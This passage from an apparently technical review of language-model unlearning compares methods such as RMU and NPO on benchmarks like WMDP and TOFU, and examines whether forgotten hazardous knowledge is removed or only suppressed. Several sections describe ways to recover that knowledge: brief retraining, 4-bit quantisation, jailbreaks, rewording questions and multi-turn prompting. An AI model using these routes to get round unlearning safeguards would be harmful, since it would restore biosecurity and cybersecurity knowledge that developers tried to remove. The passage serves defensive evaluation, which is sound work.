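Dang and colleagues compare the effect to a backdoor attack, with forget-set words as the trigger that disturbs the model's activations even in a harmless question. They model the disturbance as a random shift with variance η that spreads to the output. A larger RMU coefficient should produce a larger shift, and in their tests, accuracy on the altered questions tended to fall as the coefficient rose. Raising the coefficient to make a model forget more thoroughly can therefore also make it more fragile.

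Their remedy, random noise augmentation, adds fresh Gaussian noise with variance ν to the reference model's activations on retain texts. The retain loss then pulls the current model towards a slightly different target each time, which is meant to make it less sensitive to small disturbances. According to their theorem, the probability that the trained model resists the effect of a forget-set word is approximately

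$$\frac{1}{2}-\frac{1}{\pi}\arctan\left(\sqrt{\frac{\eta}{\nu}}\cdot\frac{1}{1+k}\right)$$

where k is the size of the loss gradient with the word present, divided by its size without the word. If k is 1 and the two variances are equal, the probability is about 0.35. With four times as much training noise it is about 0.42, and it can never exceed 0.5.

The theorem assumes that the trained model's own activations become noisy, but the training does not obviously make them so. RMU's retain loss is a squared distance, so adding zero-mean noise to its target does not change the average gradient. Any benefit for RMU would have to come from the extra randomness of individual updates.

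The remedy helped some methods more than others. The average recovery rate was 66.3 per cent for the methods that move activations and 51.7 per cent for the others. It was only 34.2 per cent for RMU and 60.9 per cent for NPO with KL. If the rate is the share of lost accuracy that the model regains, and the original accuracy was 58 per cent, RMU would rise from about 47 to 51 per cent and NPO with KL from about 28 to 46 per cent. Scores on eight other tests mostly changed by less than a point, but NPO with KL lost 2.6 points on TruthfulQA. Too much noise made the models worse again.

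The noise doesn't seem to confine unlearning to its target. Ataee and Triantafillou ran methods on WMDP with and without the noise, and it didn't change the TRIAGE class in any of the 32 pairs.

### Which text should the retain set contain?

One way to protect harmless knowledge close to the forget set is to include it in the retain set, but text from the same field can reteach hazardous knowledge, as Li and colleagues warned and Chen and colleagues' results for RMU suggest.

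Ko and colleagues tried to restore the harmless knowledge lost in unlearning by training the LLMU model on the questions it had failed. With ordinary cross-entropy, the average score on adjacent questions rose from 3.5 to 7.5, but harmful replies to the forget questions rose from zero to 10 per cent. With a KL loss, the score rose to 7.2 and harmful replies rose to 90 per cent. The KL loss trains the model to match the original model's full predictions, which probably comes close to undoing the unlearning.

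They also put the failed questions in the retain set and unlearned again, starting from the original model. This kept harmful replies at zero but did not reliably protect adjacent knowledge. Over three rounds, the average mark on adjacent questions went from 3.5 to 6.1, then to 2.4, then to 4.7, even though 100 of those questions were in the retain set each time. After every round, a new search found more adjacent questions that the model failed.

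The model may also learn to answer the retain questions while losing related knowledge. In the Challenger experiment, NPO raised accuracy on the retain questions used in training from 27.7 to 76.5 per cent, but accuracy on unseen questions about topics equally close to the forget set fell from 36.0 to 20.8 per cent. A developer who tested only the training questions would conclude that unlearning had improved the model's knowledge of nearby topics. JensUn, whose retain loss preserves the model's original predictions, left both scores almost unchanged.

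Peleg and colleagues had more success with SUITE, whose retain questions share names and sentence patterns with the forget questions but ask about different facts. This suggests that retain text can safely resemble the forget set if it leaves out the facts to forget. But SUITE didn't help every method. NPO's accuracy on harmless questions was 40.8 per cent with the older data and 39.8 with SUITE. RMU's rose from 46.9 to 49.8, but the model still revealed each supposedly forgotten fact in response to at least one form of question.

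SUITE could draw this line because it lists 25 facts to forget for each topic. WMDP's forget set consists of whole scientific papers, with no such list. A harmless article on how viruses enter cells may contain some of the same facts as a hazardous one, so an expert would have to decide which articles are safe to retain.

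## Is the knowledge gone, or only harder to reach?

A model can fail a question because its weights no longer hold the answer, or because something stops it from outputting the answer. Suppose unlearning only subtracted 10 from the logit of "Bishop" whenever the model was about to name the first person executed at Salem. The odds of the right answer would fall by a factor of about 22,000, and the model would fail an ordinary test. But everything that computes "Bishop" would still be in place, and adding 10 back to that logit would restore the answer.

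The first kind of failure is removal and the second is suppression. A developer might accept a drop of several points on MMLU, or the loss of some virology knowledge, if the targeted knowledge is really gone. The same damage is hard to justify if that knowledge returns after a little further training, especially when the developer publishes the weights and anyone can do that training. Suppression may be enough for a developer who keeps the weights private, provided that prompts can't recover the knowledge.

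In the main test, called relearning, researchers train the unlearned model a little more and check whether the forgotten content returns. The result is easy to misread, because training on the forgotten facts would teach them to any model. Deeb and Roger used a stricter version in 2024. They divided the facts into two groups with as little shared information as possible, unlearned both, retrained the model on one and tested it on the other. If the model recovers the second group, those facts were probably still in its weights. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (Xiao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) cites recovery rates above 88 per cent for leading methods under this kind of test.

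### Training on related and unrelated data

In the twelve-method study, Fan and colleagues trained the unlearned models further on either the biosecurity forget texts or unrelated tasks. These were solving mathematics problems, judging the sentiment of film reviews, and deciding whether one sentence follows from another. Both kinds of training brought back forgotten knowledge, and the forget texts generally brought back more.

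Among the methods not specifically designed for durability, gradient difference, NPO and SimNPO generally resisted fine-tuning on the forget texts better than RMU, rerouting, ELM and DPO. The order could reverse with fine-tuning on unrelated tasks, where RMU was more resistant than NPO. Fan and colleagues repeated this comparison on a larger model, Qwen2.5-14B. The table gives the model's accuracy on WMDP in per cent, with lower scores indicating better unlearning.

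| Method | After unlearning | After forget texts | After mathematics | After sentence pairs | After film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NPO | 36 | 69 | 60 | 70 | 53 |
| RMU | 32 | 79 | 32 | 35 | 36 |

Training on sentence pairs restored as much of the NPO model's score as training on the biosecurity texts did. The sentence pairs are very unlikely to have taught it the answers to WMDP questions, so most of that knowledge must have survived unlearning.

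NPO had probably damaged the model's ability to answer questions of any kind, since the NPO model scored zero on GSM8K's mathematics problems while the RMU model scored 90 per cent. Training on any task that repairs this general ability could then restore the biosecurity answers too. RMU leaves the processing of ordinary text largely intact, so training on unrelated tasks is less likely to change how the model handles biology.

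The same damage may explain part of NPO's ten-point advantage on the forget texts, since a badly damaged model needs more repair. Fan and colleagues give a similar explanation for their results on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round a model's restrictions. Methods that lower likelihood generally resisted jailbreaks better than methods that move activations, perhaps because they had left the models worse at writing. The refusal methods varied widely. ELM offered almost no resistance, while jailbreaks recovered almost nothing from models trained with IDK+AP.

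Knowledge can also return without any training, through quantisation, which stores each weight with fewer digits to save memory. If the stored values are 0.1 apart, a weight that unlearning moved from 0.52 to 0.54 rounds to 0.5 either way, so the change disappears. When Fan and colleagues quantised models to 4 bits after unlearning the Harry Potter books, NPO's score on the forget questions rose from 2.1 to 30.3. RMU's fell from 24.4 to 8.2, but its score on the retain questions also fell, from 59.6 to 25.8, so the model had mostly got worse overall. On WMDP, quantisation left the forget scores of both methods almost unchanged.

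### When a collapsed model looks durable

Ataee and Triantafillou gave the Llama-3.1-8B models from their TRIAGE study a fixed amount of retraining and measured how much WMDP accuracy returned, on a scale from 0 to 1. Models unlearned with RMU regained 0.27, and those unlearned with Adaptive RMU regained 0.30. Models unlearned with GA, gradient difference or one other destructive method regained at most 0.01.

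A low score after relearning is evidence of removal only if the model still works. The GA model had lost its general ability along with the target knowledge, and the limited retraining did not repair it, so its figures, though the best here, do not show that GA is the most durable method. This condition also casts some doubt on gradient difference's good result in the twelve-method study.

RMU's result is worse than it first appears, because the models unlearned with RMU and Adaptive RMU regained practically all the accuracy they had lost. GA's relative drop of 55 per cent took accuracy down to chance, which implies a starting accuracy of about 0.56. From that starting point, RMU's relative drop of 48 per cent is a loss of about 0.27, and Adaptive RMU's drop of 54 per cent is a loss of about 0.30.

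By the same arithmetic, DPO lost only about 0.05 in accuracy, so it had little to regain. The regained accuracy for NPO, SimNPO and DPO was somewhere between 0.06 and 0.30, but a small gain from a method that forgot little doesn't show that its forgetting lasts. Differences in how much was forgotten may also explain why Ataee and Triantafillou found that models with larger internal shifts on the forget texts regained more, with a rank correlation of 0.65. A method that changes the model more may forget more and so have more to recover.

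### Reversible and irreversible drift

One explanation for such recoveries is that unlearning often changes a model's output much more than its internal representations. Xu, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *Unlearning Isn't Deletion*, sort the outcomes of unlearning by whether the model also loses knowledge it was meant to keep and whether relearning restores what it lost. Ideally, the model loses only the targeted knowledge and relearning cannot restore it.

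To measure internal change, they used principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of activations varies most. In each layer, they measured how far the activations had moved in the plane formed by the original model's top two directions. The drift in the table below is the average over the layers. They used GA on Yi-6B for 100 successive requests to forget scientific abstracts and computer code, then retrained the model on the forget set. Accuracies are in per cent.

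| Unlearning rate | Forget accuracy: unlearned → relearned | Retain accuracy: unlearned → relearned | Drift: unlearned → relearned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 16.8 → 80.8 | 14.4 → 65.2 | 9.6 → 2.1 |
| 5 × 10⁻⁶ | 9.1 → 80.0 | 6.2 → 65.0 | 11.5 → 1.4 |
| 3 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.0 → 2.1 | 0.0 → 1.8 | 133 → 105 |

The original accuracies were 78.9 per cent on the forget set and 65.5 per cent on the retain set. After unlearning, all three models seemed ruined, but two later recovered almost completely. This was hard to predict from their accuracies. The drift was a better indicator, as it was more than ten times larger in the model that never recovered.

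Some of the regained forget accuracy is probably new learning, since the relearned scores exceed the original one. Retain accuracy is cleaner evidence, because it rose from 6.2 to 65.0 per cent even though the relearning data contained only the forget set. The model must therefore have kept most of its ability on the retain set throughout.

Xu and colleagues attribute the difference to how changes combine across layers. A small change near the output can greatly alter the probabilities while leaving the earlier representations intact. Larger changes spread over many layers compound. If each of 32 layers enlarged a signal by 1 per cent, the total increase would be 37 per cent, close to the 32 per cent from simple addition. If each layer enlarged it by 10 per cent, the total increase would be about 2,000 per cent, far more than the 320 per cent from addition. This account is rough because it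 treats the model as a plain feedforward network.

NPO entered the irreversible range less readily than GA. At the highest rate, its forget accuracy fell to 37.8 per cent and recovered to 57.0, while its retain accuracy fell to 37.9 and recovered to 45.6. Some of the damage lasted, in the retain set as well as the forget set.

In the main experiments, no method permanently removed the forget set without also damaging other knowledge, and retraining on a tenth of the forget set was enough to restore performance. Xu and colleagues found one possible exception, which combined gradient difference with WAGLE, a technique that updates only the most influential weights. Forget accuracy fell from 78.9 to 27.8 per cent and rose only to 31.5 after training on unrelated data. They call this "seemingly irreversible", and the caution is justified because they did not test relearning on the forget set,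 which had restored the other models fastest, and retain accuracy had also fallen by 14 points.

### Dominant and minor components

Xiao and colleagues (May 2026) applied principal component analysis to the activations of Llama-3.1-8B on texts it was meant to forget, and found that a few dominant components accounted for most of the variation. Unlearning mainly changed the activations along these components, and relearning often reversed over 90 per cent of that change. Changes along the many minor components were smaller but more resistant to relearning.

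Their theory predicts the share of the change along component k that relearning reverses:

$$\text{recovery}_k\approx 1-e^{-c\,\sigma_k^2\,T}$$

where σ_k² is the variance along the component, T is the number of relearning steps and c is a positive constant. Suppose cσ²T is 3 for a dominant component. Relearning then reverses 95 per cent of the change. A minor component with a hundredth of the variance recovers only 3 per cent in the same number of steps. The formula assumes that the model responds almost linearly to small changes in its weights, and that the relearning texts share the forget set's dominant components.

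Minor-component unlearning applies this idea to the loss. Before computing the forget loss, it removes the average direction and the top few components from each activation:

$$P(h)=h-\sum_{k=0}^{K-1}(h\cdot v_k)\,v_k$$

Here h is the activation, v₀ is the average direction rescaled to length 1, and the other v_k are the top components. If an activation is (8, 1) and the only direction to remove is (1, 0), then P(h) is (0, 1). The forget loss then has zero gradient with respect to the first entry.

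Xiao and colleagues added this step to RMU and to MLP Breaking, a loss that turns the outputs of the feedforward layers away from their original directions. They also tested it with CIR (Collapse of Irrelevant Representations), which removes dominant components from each gradient update. The scores below are percentages from the split-facts test described earlier.

| Method | Cybersecurity: unlearned → relearned | Biosecurity: unlearned → relearned | MMLU after cybersecurity unlearning |
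|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 28.7 → 54.6 | 26.7 → 49.8 | 52.8 |
| RMU, minor components | 28.8 → 53.9 | 28.0 → 48.7 | 49.3 |
| RMU with CIR | 28.0 → 50.5 | 27.9 → 47.6 | 64.1 |
| RMU with both | 31.7 → 43.3 | 32.2 → 39.5 | 64.7 |
| MLP Breaking | 27.3 → 55.8 | 29.9 → 58.8 | 61.8 |
| MLP Breaking, minor components | 26.0 → 52.0 | 29.1 → 57.5 | 60.4 |
| MLP Breaking with CIR | 20.2 → 37.2 | 22.1 → 29.7 | 65.0 |
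| MLP Breaking with both | 25.9 → 31.6 | 22.8 → 26.4 | 64.7 |

The original model scored 57.6 on cybersecurity, 64.0 on biosecurity and 65.1 on MMLU. The best combination stayed near chance on biosecurity after relearning and lost almost no general ability, so the kind of collapse seen with gradient ascent (GA) can't explain why the unlearning lasted.

By itself, minor-component unlearning lowered the relearned scores by only 1 to 4 points. This may be partly because it changes the loss but doesn't strictly confine the weight updates, so the activations can still move along dominant components. CIR filters the updates directly and accounts for most of the improvement in MLP Breaking. For RMU, the two techniques work much better together than separately.

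Another comparison supports the emphasis on dominant components. With MLP Breaking and CIR on cybersecurity, removing the top 32 directions gave a relearned score of 31.6 per cent. Removing 32 middle-ranking or random directions gave 36.9 and 37.6 per cent, about the same as removing none. The method can be sensitive to which directions are removed, though. On biosecurity, leaving the average direction in place raised the relearned score to 35.4 per cent, worse than CIR alone.

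### Flatter minima and a push that doesn't fade

Sharpness-aware NPO replaces the NPO loss at the current weights with the highest loss found nearby:

$$\max_{\|\delta\|\le\rho}\;\mathcal{L}_{\text{NPO}}(\theta+\delta)$$

where ρ limits the size of the disturbance δ. Suppose one set of weights has a forget loss of 0.1 that can rise to 2 after a small change, and another has a loss of 0.2 that can rise only to 0.3. Ordinary training prefers the first set and sharpness-aware training prefers the second, where a few relearning steps should restore less.

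Fan and colleagues found that sharpness-aware training made NPO more resistant to later training on both related and unrelated data. Xiao and colleagues found smaller and inconsistent gains, often with some loss of general ability. They argue that the method still separates forget texts from retain texts mainly along the dominant components of the model's representations, and that relearning easily reverses this separation.

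Yin and colleagues got a poorer result for sharpness-aware NPO on TOFU. They retrained a 1-billion-parameter model on 20 of the forget examples, tested it on the others, and scored its replies by their overlap with the true answers. The model scored 0.41 with sharpness-aware NPO and 0.35 with ordinary NPO. However, the sharpness-aware model had hardly forgotten anything before retraining, so this is a poor test of how long its forgetting lasts.

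Their own remedy, margin calibration (July 2026), is meant to keep up the push that fades under NPO. For each answer token, its penalty on the margin between the correct token and its strongest rival is

$$\frac{1}{\kappa}\log\left(1+e^{\kappa(m_\theta-m_{\text{ref}})}\right)$$

where m_θ is the current model's margin, κ is 5, and m_ref here is the retrained model's margin. The margin equals the difference between the two tokens' logits, so the push on the correct token's logit is σ(κ(m_θ − m_ref)). This is almost 1 when the margin is 2 above the retrained model's, 0.5 when the two are equal, and 0.007 when it is 1 below. The push therefore stays strong even when the correct token has become very unlikely, provided that its margin is still too high.

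The table shows the effect on the overlap score after retraining, where lower is better, and on utility.

| Original loss | Overlap after retraining: original → calibrated | Utility: original → calibrated |
|---|---|---|
| NPO | 0.35 → 0.25 | 0.30 → 0.21 |
| Sharpness-aware NPO | 0.41 → 0.20 | 0.60 → 0.03 |
| SimNPO | 0.46 → 0.03 | 0.59 → 0.18 |
| RMU | 0.47 → 0.03 | 0.57 → 0.00 |
| UNDIAL | 0.38 → 0.28 | 0.57 → 0.21 |
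| JensUn | 0.45 → 0.15 | 0.58 → 0.09 |

The utility figures before and after calibration come from different evaluation programs, which exaggerates the fall, but the fall is still severe. RMU's overlap of 0.03 means little because its utility is zero.

Collapse can't explain the whole improvement, because margin calibration reduced relearning in all 97 comparisons, including those on larger models, where MMLU scores mostly changed little. A version that doesn't need a retrained model was nearly as resistant to relearning, though it reduced average utility further, from 0.11 to 0.07. On TOFU, margin calibration often made the forget examples abnormally unlikely, which a membership inference attack can detect.

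The evidence on JensUn conflicts. It resisted relearning better than its rivals in *Unlearning That Lasts*, but its overlap score of 0.45 in the table is slightly worse than the average of 0.41 for all fourteen methods. Yin and colleagues' JensUn model, though, had forgotten much less before retraining than the models in the earlier paper. Their result is therefore better evidence about JensUn's settings on TOFU than about how well its forgetting lasts when it works.

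### Rewording and conversation

Rephrasing questions, which requires no access to the weights, was enough to draw nearly all the Challenger facts out of Peleg and colleagues' NPO model. Testing many phrasings matters because small chances add up. If each phrasing had an independent 5 per cent chance of revealing a fact, trying 15 would reveal it 54 per cent of the time. Some successes could be lucky guesses, so the fairest comparison is with a model that never learned the facts.

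Ordinary conversation can have a similar effect. Pan and Wang (2026), in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of LLM Unlearning Robustness under Multi-Turn Interaction*, asked unlearned models WMDP's biosecurity questions and then let them answer again. In one test, the model had to reconsider its answer. In another, it was told that its answer was wrong and could not choose that option again, so a random guess would be right a third of the time. The table gives percentages for Llama-3-8B-Instruct.

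| Model | First answer correct | Correct after reconsidering | Correct after a wrong option is excluded | Wrong answers changed when told of the error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 66.9 | 65.5 | 48.9 | 99.8 |
| GA | 25.0 | 41.5 | 67.5 | 58.1 |
| NPO | 24.9 | 47.8 | 60.3 | 98.6 |
| RMU | 26.9 | 26.8 | 36.8 | 17.6 |

The GA and NPO models seemed at first to have lost the knowledge, but they usually chose the right option once the wrong one was removed. The original model scored lower in that column because the questions it had first answered wrongly were hard for it.

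GA and NPO may have led the models to prefer one letter regardless of the question, in which case excluding that letter would expose an otherwise sound ranking of the options. Three of the unlearned models in the study had a first-round accuracy of exactly 24.90 per cent, which would fit such a preference. But the effect of reconsidering varied by model. After NPO, reconsidering barely changed Zephyr-7B's accuracy, from 24.7 to 25.1 per cent, though it raised accuracy from 25.5 to 36.6 per cent when NPO had a cross-entropy retain term.

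RMU held up much better in these tests. Pan and Wang suspect this is because the RMU model resists changing its answers, as it changed only 17.6 per cent of its wrong answers when told they were wrong. But that can't explain the result of the exclusion test, where the model had to choose another option and still did only slightly better than chance. RMU therefore seems fairly good at preventing questions from recovering the knowledge, even though retraining restored almost all of it in the TRIAGE study.

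Earlier turns in a conversation can also weaken forgetting. Pan and Wang had a simulated user ask a series of questions and correct any mistakes before asking a final WMDP question. With Llama, earlier questions partly restored accuracy even when they had nothing to do with biology and were not multiple-choice. With Zephyr, the format mattered more, and earlier multiple-choice questions restored accuracy whether or not they concerned biology, though related questions restored more. For RMU, the greater problem was sometimes that earlier turns about the forgotten subject could seriously impair later replies.

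## Why do published rankings of these losses disagree?

Published results for RMU on TOFU range from total collapse to fairly well-preserved utility. *Towards Effective Evaluations and Comparisons for LLM Unlearning Methods* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2024) found that its RMU models could no longer reproduce any answers, even those they were supposed to keep. *OpenUnlearning* (Dorna, Mekala and colleagues, 2025) found that RMU kept 61 per cent of the original utility and NPO kept 99 per cent. But *Scalable and Robust LLM Unlearning by Correcting Responses with Retrieved Exclusions* (2025) reports that RMU kept utility reasonably well and NPO severely reduced it. The studies used different models, but much of the disagreement comes from how researchers set the losses, what they trained on and how they scored the results.

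### Comparing methods at different strengths

How far a forget loss changes the model depends on settings such as the learning rate, the retain weight λ, the number of training steps, β in NPO and c in RMU. Suppose two methods, A and B, give these results at a weak and a strong setting.

| Method and setting | Forget questions still answered (%) | Utility (%) |
|---|---|---|
| A, weak | 40 | 60 |
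| A, strong | 15 | 50 |
| B, weak | 55 | 60 |
| B, strong | 25 | 50 |

A paper that compares loss A at its weak setting with loss B at its strong setting will report that B forgets more, because B's model answers 25 per cent of the questions and A's model answers 40 per cent. At equal utility, A forgets more. When utility is 60, A's model answers 40 per cent of the questions and B's answers 55 per cent. When utility is 50, the figures are 15 per cent for A and 25 per cent for B.

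Gradient difference also looks far too aggressive in one study and too weak in another. Dorna and colleagues used it on Llama-3.2-1B to forget 10 per cent of TOFU, and it had the highest forgetting score of the eight methods they compared. *EvoMU* (Batorski and Swoboda, 2026) reports results for the same loss, model and task, but there the average probability of the answers to be forgotten fell only from 0.88 to 0.65, compared with 0.12 in a retrained model, and utility hardly changed.

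Methods with the same name can also use different formulas, as Dorna and colleagues point out for the TOFU and MUSE versions of NPO.

### Unlearning with Control

Wang and colleagues try to solve the problem of unequal strengths by matching the methods on retained performance before comparing how much they forget. They call the framework Unlearning with Control. After unlearning, they mix the new weights θ with the original weights θ_ref:

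$$\theta_{\text{mix}}=(1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{ref}}+\alpha\,\theta$$

One way to compare unlearned models is to mix each one's weights with those of the original model. The mixture is the original model at α = 0 and the unlearned model at α = 1, so a weight that unlearning moved from 2.0 to 3.0 would be 2.4 at α = 0.4. A search finds the largest α that keeps a chosen share of the original score on retained questions (95 per cent for Phi-1.5 and 90 per cent for Llama-2-7B). The mixed models are then compared on the forget set.

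The score for both sets is extraction strength. It equals 1 − k/T, where T is the number of tokens in the answer and k is the smallest number of opening tokens the model must be given to complete the rest exactly. If the model must be given the first 5 tokens of a 20-token answer, the score is 0.75. These are the results for Llama-2-7B after unlearning 5 per cent of TOFU.

| Method | Retained questions, unmatched | Forget questions, unmatched | Retained questions, matched | Forget questions, matched |
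|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 0.83 | 0.77 | 0.83 | 0.77 |
| GA | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.78 | 0.70 |
| GA with KL | 0.20 | 0.00 | 0.72 | 0.10 |
| NPO | 0.50 | 0.09 | 0.72 | 0.11 |
| RMU | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.71 | 0.40 |

When models are not matched on retained performance, GA and RMU appear to forget perfectly, but only because the models have lost everything. Restoring enough of the original weights to bring back the retained answers also brings back most of what GA removed. GA with a KL retain term does about as well as NPO, a better result for GA than most NPO papers report.

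The matching is only approximate. Ninety per cent of 0.83 is about 0.75, and three of the four matched models fall slightly below that. Wang and colleagues also match the models only on questions about TOFU's other authors, so two matched models could still differ in how well they write or follow instructions.

Matching does not remove the effect of tuning either. For this task, NPO's matched score on the forget questions was 0.61 with a retain weight of 1, 0.11 with the weight of 20 used in the main comparison, and 0.04 with a weight of 50. Gradient difference scored 0.34 at a weight of 2, which Wang and colleagues recommend, and 0.09 at a weight of 4. They chose one setting per loss to use across tasks. If they had chosen the best setting of each loss for this task, NPO would have come first and gradient difference would have tied with GA plus KL.

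Stopping training earlier mattered more than many changes to the loss function. It reduced the forget score of GA with KL from 0.10 to 0.02 and raised the retained score.

Some variation is also unexplained. Two of the tuning tables include NPO with the same β, retain weight, model and task, yet the forget scores are 0.50 and 0.61. Unless the runs differed in some unstated way, a gap of 0.1 between two methods could easily be chance.

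### Runs that barely change the model

A run that barely changes the model, such as RMU's on Qwen3-32B in the TRIAGE study, looks very successful when only utility is charted. Weak runs of other losses cause the same problem. In Dorna and colleagues' comparison, training on refusals with ordinary cross-entropy kept 93 per cent of utility but had a forgetting score of only 0.08 out of 1. It makes sense to exclude such runs, or at least report them as failures to unlearn, before ranking methods by how little harm they do.

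### Fine-tuning before unlearning

TOFU and MUSE require fine-tuning before unlearning, and Fan and colleagues found that this fine-tuning alone makes a model worse at following instructions. *Cascade* (2026) still fine-tunes models before unlearning, starting from official instruction-tuned versions where possible.

Measuring an unlearning method's damage against a fine-tuned model can hide differences between losses. Suppose a model follows 75 per cent of instructions, fine-tuning reduces this to 50, and two unlearning methods then reduce it to 48 and 45. The methods lower the fine-tuned model's score by 2 and 5 points. We can infer little from those figures about what either method would do to the original model, because fine-tuning had already removed much of the ability it could have damaged.

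Facts added by fine-tuning may also be easier to remove than knowledge from the model's original training. When Yuan and colleagues made Llama-3-8B-Instruct forget real people, losses based on GA and NPO significantly lowered its average score on general tests. A loss can therefore do well on TOFU and badly on facts from the model's original training, even if researchers tune it carefully for both.

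### Scores based on word overlap

TOFU, MUSE and RWKU all use ROUGE, which measures how many words a reply shares with the true answer. The usual version, ROUGE-L, counts the words in the longest sequence that appears in both in the same order. If the true answer is "The author was born in the city of Lisbon", a model that repeats the sentence with "Madrid" in place of "Lisbon" matches eight of the nine words and appears to remember the fact, while a model that replies only "Lisbon" matches one and appears to have forgotten it.

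*Unlearning That Lasts* compares ROUGE-L with human judgements of 360 replies and finds poor agreement. Gemini 2.5 Flash was given the question, the true answer and the reply, and output only a yes or no on whether the reply was correct. Its judgements matched the human ones almost perfectly. Replacing ROUGE with this judge changed the ranking of methods on RWKU and the gaps between them.

Asking each question in several ways also changes the results. On the LPF dataset, the forget score rose by 31 per cent for the original model and by up to 43 per cent for the unlearned ones when a fact counted as remembered if any phrasing revealed it. Tests with a single phrasing most favour a loss that suppresses only the wording used in training.

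Neither ROUGE nor a yes-or-no judge penalises gibberish on the forget questions. *ReLearn* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) similarly argues that existing measures give too little weight to whether replies are fluent and relevant, and it adds a separate score for language quality.

### Which scores can be trusted?

Dorna and colleagues tested twelve measures of forgetting on versions of Llama-3.2-1B. They trained 30 with the facts in TOFU's 10 per cent forget set and 30 without them, varying the data format and training settings. A good measure should give higher scores to the models trained on the facts. Faithfulness is the probability that it does so for a randomly chosen pair, one from each group, so 0.5 is no better than chance.

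They also checked whether each measure gave stable results on about 400 unlearned models. In the relearning test, they trained an unlearned model and a retrained model on the forget set, then divided the rise in the retrained model's score by the rise in the unlearned model's. If the scores rise by 0.2 and 0.4 respectively, the ratio is 0.5, which suggests that the measure had missed knowledge still present in the unlearned model. The quantisation test penalises a measure if its score rises after 4-bit quantisation. The table shows six of the twelve measures, and higher values are better throughout.

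| Measure | Faithfulness | Quantisation | Relearning | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extraction strength | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.68 | 0.85 |
| Exact memorisation | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.59 | 0.80 |
| Truth ratio | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.43 | 0.73 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.82 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.72 |
| ROUGE | 0.79 | 0.93 | 0.48 | 0.70 |
| Membership inference from the loss | 0.93 | 0.48 | 0.57 | 0.66 |

Exact memorisation is the share of answer tokens that a model predicts correctly when given the correct preceding tokens. ROUGE ranks about one in five pairs of models in the wrong order. Membership inference is good at detecting whether a model has seen the facts, but quantising the model can change the result. In independent tests, Wang and colleagues also found extraction strength the most reliable of five measures when they attacked unlearned models.

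Extraction strength still has a serious flaw, which *Learning What to Forget* describes. The model has to complete the answer exactly, so if it reproduces the first 19 tokens of a 20-token answer but always gets the last one wrong, it scores zero, the same as a model that gets every token wrong. The wrong token might be a changed name, which matters, or just a difference in style.

The evidence for this ranking of measures comes from one small model and one benchmark. Dorna and colleagues also used a modified truth ratio and left forget quality, TOFU's main score, out of the twelve measures, so they did not directly test whether forget quality can be trusted.

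### Two rankings of the same models

Even with reliable measures, researchers have to decide how to combine them. Dorna and colleagues gave each of eight methods 27 tuning trials on the 10 per cent TOFU task. They scored the chosen models on forgetting, utility and privacy, where privacy means that membership inference attacks give similar results on the unlearned and retrained models. The last two columns are harmonic means.

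| Method | Forgetting | Privacy | Utility | All three | Forgetting and utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimNPO | 0.32 | 0.63 | 1.00 | 0.53 | 0.49 |
| RMU | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.52 | 0.53 |
| UNDIAL | 0.27 | 0.48 | 0.78 | 0.42 | 0.40 |
| NPO | 0.52 | 0.06 | 0.99 | 0.15 | 0.69 |
| DPO with refusals | 0.56 | 0.06 | 0.95 | 0.14 | 0.71 |
| Gradient difference | 0.97 | 0.003 | 0.79 | 0.009 | 0.87 |
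| Retrained model | 0.31 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.58 | 0.47 |

SimNPO ranks first and gradient difference last when forgetting, utility and privacy all count. Without privacy, gradient difference ranks first and SimNPO falls to sixth of the eight methods. The retrained model's score of 0.47 in the last column, calculated here from its forgetting and utility scores, would put it behind six of the eight. The measure without privacy is therefore unsuitable for someone who wants to undo the effect of particular training examples, since the retrained model is the ideal result for that purpose. It is more reasonable for removing hazardous knowledge, where forgetting more than a retrained model would is acceptable.

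The three-part ranking also has a weakness. Dorna and colleagues chose each method's settings using only forgetting and utility, because measuring privacy requires a retrained model, which a developer wouldn't have. That choice favours settings that forget too much, which lowers the methods' privacy scores in the final ranking. NPO might have had a much better privacy score at a setting that forgot less.

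### Letting a program search for the loss

Batorski and Swoboda doubt that any one loss is best for every task, and they built EvoMU, a system that searches for a new loss for each benchmark. A small language model, Qwen3-4B-Thinking, writes candidate losses as short programs. Each program may use only the average log-probabilities of the forget and retain answers under the current model and the reference model. EvoMU trains a model with each candidate, scores the result with equal weight on forgetting and utility, and has the language model revise the best candidates. A full search tries 65 losses and takes 10 to 20 hours on two A100 GPUs.

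The best losses differed substantially between TOFU, MUSE and WMDP. Many were simple and used no reference model, which fits the results for SimNPO and WGA. Batorski and Swoboda tested whether a loss carries over by applying the one found on TOFU's 5 per cent task, unchanged, to the other benchmarks. Each cell gives the scores on the material to forget and the material to keep, in that order.

| Benchmark | Loss found on that benchmark | Loss found on TOFU 5% |
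|---|---|---|
| WMDP biology: accuracy, then MMLU (%) | 25, 53 | 33, 62 |
| MUSE News: forget questions, then retain questions | 51.2, 48.0 | 64.2, 50.5 |
| MUSE Books: forget questions, then retain questions | 7.3, 53.6 | 28.2, 46.8 |

The TOFU loss worked about as well on the 10 per cent TOFU task as the loss found on that task. On WMDP it forgot less but preserved more than the loss found there, so it is hard to say which is better. It failed on the news articles, where the model still answered the forget questions about as well as before unlearning. This transfer test is stronger evidence that the losses are task-specific than the difference in their formulas is, since two searches on the same benchmark might also find different formulas.

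EvoMU's lead over older methods is less certain. Its search tries dozens of losses and optimises the kinds of score that the paper later reports. For MUSE, the paper's figures for NPO and SimNPO are identical to those in the original SimNPO paper, so Batorski and Swoboda probably copied them instead of rerunning the methods. They did tune SimNPO extensively on the 10 per cent TOFU task, and it still did worse overall.

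The search also rewards complete removal. On the 5 per cent TOFU task, the EvoMU model's replies had no overlap with the forgotten answers, while the retrained model's replies had an overlap of 0.39. A search aimed at matching the retrained model would need a different goal and would probably produce a different loss.

### Forget sets that don't match what the model knows

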